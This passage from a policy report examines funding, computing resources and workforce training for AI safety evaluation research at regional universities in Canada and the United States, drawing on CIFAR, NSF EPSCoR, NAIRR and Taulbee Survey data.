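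For the second round, CIFAR (2025) asked for projects led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists the eight winning projects. None of their first-named leaders was a CIFAR chair, two were at the University of British Columbia and two were at the University of Waterloo. One of the Waterloo projects will test whether a "red-team" AI can protect public consultations from manipulation by other AI systems, and one of the British Columbia projects will develop ways to certify AI for particular professional jobs.

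Both are large research universities, so the second round extended the programme, but not far beyond the top institutions. Smaller institutions have joined as partners. The University of Regina is helping to build a tool for detecting foreign interference, and First Nations University, a small and mainly teaching institution in Saskatchewan, is working on Indigenous governance of AI.

Brock University, a mid-sized university near Niagara Falls, has a larger role. Brooks (2025) reports in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* that Blessing Ogbuokiri of Brock co-directs a network building safety and bias tests for Nigerian Pidgin English. Language models often mistake Pidgin for offensive speech. The other co-director is at York University in Toronto, so the table does not count the network as regional. The second network, on fake evidence in court, has a co-director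 at Waterloo.

*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) announced four Alignment Project awards as Canada's part in the British-led scheme. All four went to the University of Toronto or the University of Alberta in Edmonton. One of the Alberta projects aims to estimate the risk of failures so rare that ordinary testing would never catch them.

*National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reported that the government pledged another C$50 million for the Canadian institute in June, matching the amount announced at its launch. The number of CIFAR chairs will also rise from 143 to nearly 200, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. If future safety grants go mainly to chairs, as they did in the first round, this will probably help the three cities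 most, though some chairs work at British Columbia and Waterloo. Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* reports that CIFAR was also seeking up to three more Solution Networks, with an April 2026 deadline.

### American research money

CAISI's entire budget of $10 million a year is smaller than the funding for Britain's Alignment Project, so it could not run grants on that scale. American research groups can seek private money instead. The AI Safety Fund has more than $10 million from AI developers and philanthropists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, a large research university far from the main hubs. The university's project evaluates the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer, which is the sort of work CAISI does.

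Much more public money is available for research in general. In its 2026 round of collaborative EPSCoR awards, the NSF gave $39.9 million to eight four-year projects across 16 of the eligible states and territories. Six of the eight use AI in some way, for example to find fungi that help wheat survive drought or to recover rare minerals. None is about whether AI systems are safe. A university in one of these projects may hire people who know machine learning and later assign them to evaluation, but it can't use the award to fund that work.

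Four other EPSCoR awards may be more useful because they pay for things that researchers in many fields can share. The NSF says the Oklahoma project will expand computing facilities for staff and students across the state and create a support hub for AI and machine learning. The Puerto Rico project will train people and build up research facilities for AI in energy, remote sensing and secure communications.

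Congress set rising targets for the share of NSF's money that goes to EPSCoR institutions, but gave the agency some flexibility in meeting them. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, NSF must meet the targets "to the maximum extent practicable" and must still choose proposals on merit. It can also count all of a joint award if the lead institution is in an EPSCoR jurisdiction, even when partners elsewhere spend part of the money.

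NSF probably met the 2024 target of 16 percent. The *Established Program to Stimulate Competitive Research (EPSCoR) Report to Congress* puts total NSF funding in these jurisdictions that year at $1,306 million, which meets the target if the budget counted under the law was no more than about $8.2 billion. It was probably below that, because NSF's entire budget was about $9 billion and the law excludes large parts of it, such as polar operations and the running costs of research facilities. This is a rough comparison because the $1,306 million includes some spending on major equipment that the law may not count. It is too early to judge the 2026 target, because the fiscal year ended only in September.

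EPSCoR itself supplied $268 million, about a fifth of the 2024 total. The rest came from NSF's ordinary programmes, so a regional university seeking money for AI research has reason to look beyond EPSCoR. When reviewers recommend a proposal from an EPSCoR jurisdiction but the ordinary programme can't afford it alone, EPSCoR can pay part of the cost. It did this for 298 awards in 2024, at an average of about $220,000. This co-funding is probably the most promising part of EPSCoR for a group that wants to study AI evaluation, because the researchers choose the subject and don't have to fit it into a state's plan for areas such as wheat or minerals.

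### Minority-serving institutions

Some regional universities are minority-serving institutions, a legal status that depends on a college's mission or on who studies there. A college can qualify as Hispanic-serving, for example, if at least a quarter of its undergraduates are Hispanic. *Federal Research* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that minority-serving institutions, including historically Black and tribal colleges, received almost 15 percent of federal university research money in fiscal 2022, up from just over 9 percent in 2018. Total funding also grew, so the amount they received roughly doubled, to about $6.5 billion.

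Most of this apparently large shift towards colleges that used to miss out came from a change in which colleges were counted. As more students from minority groups enrolled, more universities passed the thresholds, and their existing grants began to count towards the total. GAO estimated that funding for institutions that qualify through enrolment did not grow at a statistically different rate from funding for other institutions. Historically Black colleges did gain, with their share of the money rising from less than 1 percent to 1.5 percent while their number hardly changed.

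GAO's figures cover all of science and engineering without separating out AI, and they stop in 2022. Conditions have worsened since then. GAO found at least 75 federal research programmes aimed at minority-serving institutions between 2022 and 2024. By May 2025, agencies had terminated some awards under at least ten of them and paused others for review. Officials cited the new administration's priorities. Four of the five agencies GAO examined closely had also paused some of their outreach. Outreach matters to small colleges, and staff at four of the six institutions GAO interviewed said visits from federal officials had helped connect them with research money.

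NSF has kept making EPSCoR awards in 2026, so regional universities can still get federal money. But a college that builds a research group on a federal grant now has to plan for the risk that the government will cancel the grant halfway through.

### What a small evaluation group costs

A small group for testing AI systems might consist of a professor who spends a quarter of their time on the work, a postdoctoral researcher and two doctoral students. The following budget for an American university uses round figures for illustration, and real salaries vary a lot between universities.

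| Yearly cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| A quarter of a professor's salary and benefits | $45,000 |
| One postdoctoral researcher | $85,000 |
| Two doctoral students, including tuition | $110,000 |
| Access to AI models and cloud computing | $40,000 |
| Travel, equipment and outside reviewers | $20,000 |
| **Direct costs** | **$300,000** |
| Overhead at 50 percent of direct costs | $150,000 |
| **Total** | **$450,000** |

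Overhead is the university's charge for buildings, libraries, accountants and other things that every project uses. Universities add it to the direct costs, so a rate of 50 percent takes a third of the final award. If a funder offers $300,000 and expects it to cover overhead too, the group has $200,000 to spend on research and would lose nearly all of the money for its two doctoral students. Many American universities don't charge overhead on tuition, which would reduce the charge somewhat.

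The next table compares typical awards with the $450,000. It assumes that a pound is worth $1.35 and a Canadian dollar 72 US cents, and that an average Alignment Project grant lasts two years, like the one in Tübingen.

| Award | Per year, in US dollars | Share of the group's cost |
|---|---|---|
| British systemic safety grant, at the maximum | $270,000 | 60% |
| Alignment Project, average | $300,000 | 67% |
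| Canadian Solution Network | $250,000 | 56% |
| Canadian Alignment Project award | $120,000 | 26% |
| Canadian Catalyst grant, first round | $72,000 | 16% |
| Canadian Catalyst grant, second round | $50,000 | 11% |
| EPSCoR collaboration, 2026 average | $1,250,000 | 277% |

The table slightly understates what grants can cover in Britain and Canada, where researchers usually earn less than in the United States and Canadian grants don't normally pay professors' salaries. Even so, no single safety award would cover the group, and a Catalyst grant would barely pay for the postdoctoral researcher. Only the EPSCoR award is large enough, but two to six institutions share each one and must spend the money on research into subjects such as snow and wheat.

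### Concentrating the money or spreading it

Funders disagree about whether to concentrate research money in the strongest groups or spread it across regions. Those who favour concentration argue that difficult research needs experienced people working near each other. CIFAR's programme directors, Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot, described their aim as a "critical mass of skilled talent". Valérie Pisano, who runs the Montreal institute, told McLauchlan that the institute wants to keep talented researchers and make sure they have the resources to do their work. The budget above supports concentration up to a point, because even three or four people cost $450,000 a year, and a funder that divides its money among too many places will not get a viable group in any of them.

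People who want to spread the money reply that funders can't find all the good researchers by looking in the same places. Congress gave this reason for EPSCoR. There is also a scientific argument for having many separate teams. When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at the company, said that the field needs independent teams "testing different assumptions and approaches". This argument supports variety but not necessarily geographic spread, because three teams in London could also take different approaches.

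EPSCoR offers the best evidence on the effects of spreading government money by region, since it has run for more than 40 years. NSF measures its success by each jurisdiction's share of the agency's research money. The first five states joined in 1980 with an average share of 0.19 percent, which had risen to 0.39 percent by 2020–2024. The groups that joined in 1985, 1987 and 1992 increased their shares by between 79 and 119 percent. Those that joined from 2000 onwards started with higher shares, which have grown by only 17 percent.

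Individual states differ widely from the averages. Idaho's share more than quadrupled, and Alabama's grew to well over the limit that would usually apply if Congress had not frozen the programme's list. Maine's share was slightly lower after 44 years in the programme, and Wyoming's ended at the level where it started.

These are NSF's figures on its own programme, and they don't show what would have happened without it. States joined because their share was low, so some would probably have improved anyway. But NSF left out Missouri, Tennessee and Utah, which are no longer eligible and may include some of the programme's biggest successes. The figures are good evidence that a state with little research can catch up a bit, but much weaker evidence that EPSCoR was the reason. They also suggest that catching up takes decades, which is too slow for a national body that needs people to test next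 year's models.

For AI safety, the size of the grants may matter as much as the choice between hubs and regions. Yoshua Bengio, who won a C$100,000 Catalyst grant in the first round, could use it to add to a large laboratory he already had, but a professor at a university with no AI safety group couldn't start one with that amount. A programme of small grants can therefore mostly help researchers who already have funding, even if it appears to spread money widely. If Canada wanted a new evaluation group in a place like Saskatchewan, it would have to make fewer, larger awards and reserve at least one for somewhere new.

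NSF has tried several ways of combining the two approaches. In 2024 it put $47 million into new EPSCoR projects involving 58 institutions. Half of these mainly teach undergraduates, so the money did reach colleges like Farmington. NSF also spent $16.7 million on 63 fellowships that send academics from EPSCoR jurisdictions to work at leading research centres and bring back what they learn. A national safety body could copy the fellowships fairly cheaply by hosting regional professors for a few months.

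Congress told NSF to run a five-year pilot for joint projects in which universities with little federal research money would get at least 35 percent of each award. This would stop a large university from adding a small college to its application and then keeping nearly all the money. New York has instead put $55 million into a testing centre at Binghamton, which concentrates the money, but outside a hub.

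## Computing power for safety research

A research group with funding for staff may also need compute, meaning processors, memory and the time to use them. Safety projects range from those that need almost none to those that need more than most universities own. American researchers can use compute from national programmes free of charge, and several regional schemes plan to share more of it. But these schemes exist mainly to help scientists use AI, and testing AI for safety is at most a small part of their purpose.

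### What each kind of work needs

The cheapest way to study a model is to send it questions over the internet and record its answers. The company offering the model runs it on its own machines, so the researcher needs only a laptop, an account and money for fees. If Scale put each of DualChem's 600 questions once to each of about 30 models, it collected around 18,000 answers, which would fit in a spreadsheet. Farmington could handle that as easily as Vermont. However, the researcher sees only what the model writes, and the company can change or withdraw the model before anyone repeats the test.

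A researcher who wants more control can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public. Parameters are the numbers, often billions, that determine how a model responds. To run at a useful speed, a model usually needs all its parameters in the memory of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The memory required is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes. Seven billion parameters at two bytes each need 14 GB, which fits easily on a single 80 GB GPU.

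The largest models are much harder to run. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 GB of memory, plus working memory for the text it is handling. A machine with eight 80 GB GPUs has only 640 GB, so the researcher would need two of them with a fast connection between them. Some newer GPUs have much more than 80 GB, and one machine with eight of those may be enough.

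Another option is to compress the model. At half a byte per parameter, the trillion-parameter model takes 500 GB and fits on one of the older machines. But compression rounds the parameters, which can change the model's behaviour, so a safety test of the compressed version may not apply to the original. A project at the University of Utah examines whether compressed language models are "accurate, robust & fair" (Geva, 2024, *Broadening Access to AI resources through the National AI Research Resource*).

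Studying a model's internals takes storage as well as memory, because researchers record the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it processes text. A typical model with seven billion parameters has 32 layers, and each passes on 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). At two bytes per number, recording every layer takes about 262 GB for a million tokens, roughly the length of several long novels. Recording a single layer takes about 8 GB, so a researcher who knows which layer to study can save a lot of disk space.

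Retraining a model takes the most memory. With a common optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, full retraining needs about 16 bytes per parameter:

- two for the parameter itself
- two for its gradient, which shows how to adjust it
- four for a more precise copy of the parameter
- eight for two running averages based on past gradients

At 16 bytes per parameter, training all seven billion parameters of a model takes 112 GB of memory. A method that needs less memory keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of new ones. If the new set is 1 percent of the size of the original, the total falls to about 15 GB. Safety researchers can use this method to check, for example, how easily someone could remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

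| Task | Memory | 80 GB GPUs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Run 7 billion parameters at two bytes | 14 GB | 1 |
| Run 70 billion parameters at two bytes | 140 GB | 2 |
| Run 1 trillion parameters at one byte | 1,000 GB | 13 |
| Retrain 7 billion parameters, cheaper method | 15 GB | 1 |
| Retrain 7 billion parameters in full | 112 GB | 2 |
| Retrain 70 billion parameters in full | 1,120 GB | 14 |
| Retrain 1 trillion parameters in full | 16,000 GB | 200 |

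These are minimums, because they leave out working memory.

Most academics can already do some of this work. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time. If each has 80 GB of memory, four GPUs can run a model with 70 billion parameters or fully retrain one with seven billion, but they can't run one with a trillion.

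Researchers could rent more computing power, but 85 percent of those surveyed had no budget for cloud computing. The small evaluation group described earlier had $40,000 a year for model access and cloud services. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU per hour, that whole budget would rent an eight-GPU machine for about 12 weeks.

Allen and Taufer also report that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from universities. This gap matters less for safety testing than for building models, because testing a finished model usually takes far less computing than training it.

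### Borrowing from the National AI Research Resource

American researchers who need more computing power can apply to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a partnership led by the National Science Foundation. Federal agencies, companies and nonprofits supply the machines and services.

NAIRR began on a much smaller scale than its designers wanted. According to Geva, an NSF official, a task force required by Congress proposed a $2.6 billion initiative in January 2023. In October 2023 an executive order gave NSF 90 days to start a pilot instead. Partners outside government offered about $80 million in goods and services, and NSF asked for $30 million for the pilot's second year.

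According to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, applicants to the pilot had to be in the United States and work for a university, a non-profit group, a government body, or a small company with a federal grant. The call was not limited to research universities, so a professor at Farmington was as eligible as one at Stanford, though some machines had their own rules.

The main document in an application was a three-page project description. Applicants had to explain the scientific goal, estimate and justify the compute and storage required, describe the support their team would need, and show that the team was ready to start. Writing this description is much less work than writing a normal grant proposal, but the estimate is difficult for someone who has never used a large computer. The memory calculations above would be a start, but the applicant would also need to work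 out the running time.

Reviewers considered requests in monthly batches. Argonne said that a request that arrived by the 15th would get an answer by the end of the month, but in August 2024 Geva told applicants to expect eight to ten weeks. The longer estimate is more believable for that period, because about 80 requests were under review and 1.5 more were arriving each day, so the backlog equaled almost eight weeks of applications. NAIRR Pilot (2025) later offered small start-up projects a faster route, with awards within two weeks.

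Successful applicants could use specific resources for twelve months. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists GPUs, training datasets, and tokens and credits for AI services among them. According to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, NAIRR would move a good project to another system if its chosen one didn't have enough capacity available. Recipients had to do little in return. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* lists updates after one month and six months, then a three-page final report.

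NAIRR gives researchers computing time but no money. A professor can receive thousands of hours on a supercomputer and have nobody to use them, because the award won't pay a student's stipend. For a teaching college, the lack of a stipend may be a bigger obstacle than the application.

Researchers can also get computing time from older programmes. *Resources and Funding Opportunites for Research and Education* (Apon, 2026) reports that ACCESS, another NSF service, gives small allocations to anyone who can describe their project in a paragraph. The National Research Platform pools more than 1,400 GPUs from 84 organisations and offers to manage equipment that colleges keep on campus. Georgia Tech (2026) announced in October that it was opening Nexus, an AI supercomputer built with NSF support, to researchers across the country.

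### From the pilot to a permanent service

The NAIRR pilot began in January 2024 and was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026). NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), published in September 2025, called for proposals to create an operations centre to run a permanent version, with a deadline of February 2026.

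The San Diego Supercomputer Center won the award and will run the operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the funding at $35 million over five years. The centre will build a single website for applications, coordinate the organisations that supply resources, and provide training and support. It must also find out what stops researchers from making full use of AI.

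The funding comes to $7 million a year for coordination and support, not for a new national supercomputer. NAIRR will still rely on its partners for machines and services, so how much compute it can lend depends on what they keep offering. Allen and Taufer note that NSF's current award for ACCESS, another national programme, ends in 2027, and that the new centre is still defining how the permanent NAIRR will work.

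### Who has received the compute

NAIRR grew from about 100 projects in July 2024 to more than 620 by January 2026, and NSF reported over 800 research projects in September 2026. NSF does not appear to have published what share of the projects went to EPSCoR jurisdictions, to minority-serving institutions or to research on AI safety.

In July 2024, NAIRR had projects in 29 states and Washington, D.C. Only 25 states are outside EPSCoR, so at least four of the 29 were EPSCoR states. By January 2026, NAIRR had reached all 50 states and Puerto Rico, which include 26 of the 28 EPSCoR jurisdictions. If each of those 26 had only one project, together they would have about 4 percent of all projects. Their actual share is probably higher, but reaching all 50 states doesn't prove that NAIRR has spread its compute evenly.

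Older data suggest that it may not have. According to Allen and Taufer, R1 universities (those in the top official category for research) accounted for about 71 percent of the users of national computing resources and roughly three-quarters of the computing time between 2014 and 2023. R1 universities include many outside the hubs, such as Arkansas, so these figures reflect the difference between research universities and teaching colleges more than distance from San Francisco. The data also predate NAIRR.

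Even less information is available on minority-serving institutions. Apon lists a computing consortium for them among the services NSF offers, but does not say how many NAIRR projects they have.

Safety was part of NAIRR from the beginning. The pilot's call listed "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" first among the subjects the program aimed to support, and FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* mentions language model safety as one of the topics of those projects. Bruch's account of the permanent resource refers instead to "AI interpretability, security and trust", which could still include much of the same research.

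It is harder to say how much of this work NAIRR has supported. Apon describes five research projects in some detail, on water, battlefield medicine, farm pests, Alzheimer's disease and deepfakes. Only the deepfake project, at the University of Rochester, is close to the work of a national safety body. It used a supercomputer at the University of Illinois to improve detection of fake audio and video. The farm pest project, at Iowa State, is in an EPSCoR jurisdiction. NSF probably picked these examples to show variety, so one in five isn't a reliable estimate of the share of NAIRR projects related to safety.

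### NSF's regional hubs

NSF also wants states and regions to build their own shared computing. Its 2026 call for proposals, *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (NSF 26-513), describes a programme with about $100 million in funding. NSF expects to make ten awards in each round, typically of $4 million to $12 million over five years. Each state or multi-state region can have only one award, and each institution can take part in only one proposal.

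A hub is a consortium of universities and colleges, usually with companies, charities and state governments. NSF will pay for coordination, training, and the specialists who run the computing systems and help researchers use them, but it will not pay for computers. Members must find the money for machines or cloud services themselves and show, with letters of commitment or similar documents, that the compute will be available for all five years.

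Typical awards range from $800,000 to $2.4 million a year. If overhead takes a third and each specialist costs $150,000, a hub could pay for three to ten specialists, provided it spent nothing on its other duties. Even three would be a big improvement for colleges that have nobody to ask.

The argument for this design is that a modest amount of federal money can attract much more from others. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in NSF's announcement that regional partners would together reach a scale that "no federal program" could achieve alone. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell intend to support participants, although NSF does not specify whether they will offer gifts, discounts or something else.

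One objection is that a state needs money or wealthy backers before it can get help. New York already has Empire AI, its state-backed computing consortium, but a poorer state would first have to raise millions of dollars. Allen and Taufer found that the median R1 university in an EPSCoR state spent $6.1 million on computing research in fiscal 2024, compared with $14.9 million for R1 universities elsewhere. They warn that researchers in EPSCoR states may find it easier to join large computing projects than to lead them. They were discussing a different NSF programme, but the same problem could easily arise here.

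To protect smaller institutions, NSF requires each proposal to explain how the hub will serve them, including community and technical colleges, and reviewers will judge that plan. A community college may also lead a proposal. States that aren't ready can apply for a planning grant or wait for the next annual deadline, in November 2027.

Each hub will write its own rules for dividing up the compute. The programme's purpose is to speed up science with AI, and the call does not mention testing AI systems for dangerous abilities. A hub could count such tests as scientific research, but it could also give chemists and crop scientists priority over safety researchers. The best time for a safety group to ask for a share is while its state's consortium is still writing the proposal.

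Hubs also carry a financial risk. NSF warns that its awards may include a clause allowing the government to end them "for convenience", meaning even if the hub is not at fault. The partners could then have a supercomputer but no money to pay the people who run it.

The first deadline was 4 November 2026, and NSF has not yet announced any winners.

### The Southeast consortium

On 8 October 2026 the White House announced the Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium, a similar plan by a group of southern universities. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. Gregory (2026) reports in *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium* that the consortium has 15 founding universities in ten states. "UK" in the title means the University of Kentucky.

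| State | Founding universities |
|---|---|
| Alabama | Alabama, Auburn |
| Arkansas | Arkansas |
| Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Louisiana | Louisiana State |
| Mississippi | Mississippi, Mississippi State |
| Missouri | Missouri |
| Oklahoma | Oklahoma, Oklahoma State |
| South Carolina | South Carolina |
| Tennessee | Tennessee, Vanderbilt |
| Texas | Texas at Austin, Texas A&M |

Seven of the ten states are EPSCoR jurisdictions, and ten of the 15 universities are in them. At least three members, Mississippi, Oklahoma and South Carolina, also belong to the NIST AI Consortium, so they could in theory use the shared machines for their consortium work. But all 15 founders are sizeable research universities, and none is mainly a teaching institution.

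Kentucky's president, Eli Capilouto, spoke of "$1 billion already collectively invested in SI capabilities". This is past investment, averaging about $67 million per member, and the universities have not said that they will pool it. *U of A Joins Consortium to Power Computing and Research* (Gregory and Albertson, 2026) does not explain what counts as an SI capability. The $1 billion could include buildings, salaries and machines that each university bought for its own use, in which case much less than $1 billion worth of equipment would be available to share.

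The consortium's stated purpose is scientific research in general. Arkansas's research chief, Margaret Sova McCabe, expects breakthroughs in food systems, materials science, supply chains and health care. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt among founding members of Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium* (2026) adds that members will share data and support projects too big for one campus. None of the three universities mentions AI safety or evaluation in its announcement.

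The announcements also leave out nearly everything a researcher would need to know to plan a project, including where the shared machines will be, when they will open, who will pay to run them, and how members will divide the time. It is also unclear whether a small college in Mississippi could use them, or only the two founding universities in that state. The consortium looks like a natural candidate for an NSF hub, and NSF would require it to settle many of these questions, but the announcements don't mention any plan to apply.

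### Where shared compute falls short

Waiting for computing time is a particular problem for safety testing, because a tester may lose the chance to examine a new model before the public starts using it. The NAIRR pilot's start-up awards, which are approved in two weeks, would help with small tests. Requests for larger tests could still take weeks to approve, and on a traditional supercomputer each job then waits in a queue. Commercial services don't always avoid these delays, since NAIRR had paused requests for some cloud providers in September 2025.

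Universities also lack people who know how to run the machines. Splitting a trillion-parameter model across 16 GPUs takes skill, and a professor working alone could spend weeks on it before sending the model a first prompt. Scotty Strachan, who works on research computing for Nevada's public colleges, said in a talk published by CASC (2026), an association of academic computing centres, that campuses buy equipment but don't hire professionals, which leaves support teams small and unstable. CASC's *Regional Collaboration as Strategic Infrastructure* (2026) argues that not every institution can still sustain a full range of research computing alone, and that institutions should share the work regionally. CASC has an interest in making this argument, but the calculations above support it, at least for the largest models.

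Security is harder to provide on a shared machine. A group developing a test like DualChem would have to keep dangerous questions, and especially dangerous answers, away from the machine's other users. NAIRR has a branch for sensitive data called NAIRR Secure, but Apon described it in January 2026 as a set of demonstrations. Of the three Apon listed, two were medical and the third was about generating artificial data from real records. Protecting patients' privacy requires some of the same controls as protecting instructions for making a poison, such as strict limits on who can log in, but a national safety body might not approve the same system for both.

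Shared compute also gives universities little extra access to closed models, whose parameters companies keep private. Anthropic and OpenAI are NAIRR partners, and the programme's tokens and credits can pay for queries to commercial models, so a regional university can study how these models behave. But it can't record a closed model's internal activations or fully retrain the model on a shared supercomputer, because it has no copy of the model. To test an unreleased model, it would need the company's permission, perhaps through a project with CAISI.

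## Researchers, students and training

Money and computing time are of little use to a safety group without people who know how to test an AI system. Regional research universities train many of America's AI specialists but probably lose many of them when these graduates take their first jobs. Teaching colleges lose students earlier, because few of these colleges have a professor who could supervise a safety project. Public programmes meant to spread AI training mostly teach people to use AI rather than test it.

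### From student to evaluator

Nobody needs a licence to evaluate AI systems, and people enter the field by different routes. A typical student takes courses in programming, statistics and machine learning, then does a research project under someone who already runs evaluations. The student then spends a few months on a placement with a national safety body, an AI company or a testing group, learning things that universities rarely teach, such as how to keep dangerous test questions secure, before moving into a job.

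The skills depend on the role:

| Role | Main skills | Usual preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation researcher | Test design, statistics, programming, knowledge of how models work | A doctorate or a long research project |
| Subject expert | Judging whether an answer is correct and whether it could help someone do harm | A doctorate or long practice in a field such as chemistry or medicine |
| Red teamer | Cybersecurity, finding ways around safeguards, careful record-keeping | Security courses and a lot of practice |
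| Standards expert | Precise drafting, knowledge of testing and regulation, negotiation | A technical career, then years on committees |

A regional university may already employ some of these people. DualChem's reviewers needed to know chemistry rather than machine learning, and even a small college has chemists. Evaluation researchers are much harder to find or train outside a hub.

### Where students drop out

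Many students take little AI coursework. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey with responses from 56 American computing departments. Sixty percent did not require an AI course for their general computing degree, and only 34 percent had offered more than two different AI courses that year. Ninety-five percent said a lack of teachers was the main obstacle to offering more.

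Those were large departments, which typically award more than 200 undergraduate degrees a year. Smaller colleges are probably worse off. Cowit and colleagues also held 32 online discussions with 202 people involved in AI teaching, and concluded that small and poorly funded institutions lack computing power, technical support, teachers with AI expertise and time to retrain existing teachers.

Coursework is still the easiest part of training to fix. An ordinary AI course teaches students to build a model but not to check whether a test measures what it is supposed to. They can learn much of the second skill in statistics and psychology courses, which most colleges already offer.

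Supervised research is harder, because the student needs a professor who knows the field. A college like Farmington may have no such professor, and research universities also have trouble hiring. According to *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, part of the Computing Research Association's yearly Taulbee Survey of North American computing departments, departments tried to hire 388 assistant professors in 2025 and filled 303 of the posts. Of the reasons departments gave for unfilled posts of any rank, 46 percent were that candidates had turned down their offers, and only 21 percent were that the department couldn't find a suitable person.

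Placements are harder for students who live far from the hubs. The companies with the most capable models are there, so a student from Kansas may have to pay San Francisco rents for a summer. One new American programme could help with this step and the next. In July 2026 NSF announced the first awards under its CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service, which extends an older scheme in which students receive scholarships and then work for the government. The colleges it funds will teach students to use AI in cyber defence and to build AI systems that withstand attack. This is close to CAISI's work on security, although a graduate could spend the whole period of service on ordinary cybersecurity, such as protecting an agency's email.

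Graduates also need jobs. CAISI has little money for hiring, and most federal civil-service posts are open only to US citizens, while half of the computer science doctorates in the 2025 survey went to students from abroad.

### Where new doctorates go

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, has the newest figures on AI doctorates, which cover the US and Canada in 2024. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* is a year more recent but covers all computing doctorates from American universities.

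| First job | AI doctorates, 2024 | All computing doctorates, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 62.7% | 61.7% |
| Academia | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| Government | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Other or unemployed | 3.7% | 3.2% |

Stanford HAI also puts industry's share of AI doctorates at 65 percent, but that figure excludes the people in the last row. The computing figures exclude 578 of 2,093 graduates because their departments didn't know what kind of job they had taken.

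Only 44 of the computing graduates are known to have gone into government in 2025, across all agencies and all kinds of computing. Even if all 44 had gone into testing AI systems, they would have made a modest national workforce.

Stanford HAI argues that the recent trend goes against the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of new AI doctorates who took academic jobs rose from 79 to 145, while the number going into industry hardly changed, from 280 to 288. The trend may not last, though. Among departments that answered the Taulbee Survey every year, industry's share of all computing doctorates fell to 54.8 percent in 2024 but rose again to 61.4 percent in 2025.

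An academic job may also be temporary. Many new doctoral graduates take a postdoctoral post for a few years, and only 17 percent of the assistant professors hired in 2025 came straight from a doctorate.

These national averages don't show whether graduates of regional universities stay nearby. The Taulbee Survey also isn't representative of regional institutions and provides almost no information about places like Farmington. Of the 141 departments that took part, 109 were at R1 universities, and only six were in towns rather than cities or suburbs.

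The regional evidence on where people train is better. Stanford HAI lists the ten universities that awarded the most doctorates in AI software in 2024, using a broad definition that includes much of computing and applied mathematics. Only three of the ten (MIT, Berkeley and Stanford) are in an AI hub. The other seven, led by Georgia Tech with 155, awarded 830 of the 1,182 doctorates. Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Seattle could reasonably count as hubs too, which would leave four universities outside the hubs (Georgia Tech, Illinois, Michigan and the University of California, San Diego) with 493 doctorates.

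The large research universities outside the hubs have plenty of doctoral students. If they lack safety researchers, it is because few of those students choose the subject or because they leave after graduating.

### Pay and departing professors

Money is the usual explanation for why AI researchers leave universities. Education Research Report's *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026) summarises a study that followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades by linking their publications to US Census employment records. The top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. Researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more, so the public also loses some of their work.

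That gap applies to a few top researchers, and a typical assistant professor in Oklahoma is unlikely to be turning down a million dollars. But even a much smaller gap matters to someone choosing between a company and the $85,000 postdoctoral position in the budget above, especially since $85,000 is what the position costs the university and the researcher's pay is lower.

Professors who already have jobs rarely leave for industry. The 109 departments that reported on departures in 2025 lost 267 faculty members:

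| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Retired | 105 |
| Moved to another academic job | 101 |
| Took a non-academic job | 20 |
| Switched to part-time work | 11 |
| Died, other or unknown | 30 |

Five times as many professors left for another academic job as for a job outside academia, so regional universities may face more competition for faculty from other universities than from companies like Google. The Computing Research Association doesn't report whether these professors moved to or from a hub, and some may have left one for somewhere cheaper. The figures also exclude people who went into industry straight after a doctorate.

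The number of tenure-track faculty fell at every rank in 2025, for the first time in the six years the survey compares. Departments still expect to have about 12 percent more assistant professors within a year, but they will fall short if a fifth of their searches fail again.

### Training teachers from Hawaii

The University of Hawaii at Hilo, a small, mainly teaching institution, leads a project to help computing teachers at minority-serving institutions. NSF's *NAIRR Pilot Expansion* lists a $300,000 grant for June 2025 to November 2026. The university's partners are the Computing Research Association, New Mexico State University and the University of Alaska.

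The project was a response to the shortage of teachers. It planned online discussions and then an in-person meeting to help teachers share what works, add AI to undergraduate courses and learn to use NAIRR's free computing in class. This is a sensible use of a small grant, since a professor who learns to teach a new course can repeat it every year.

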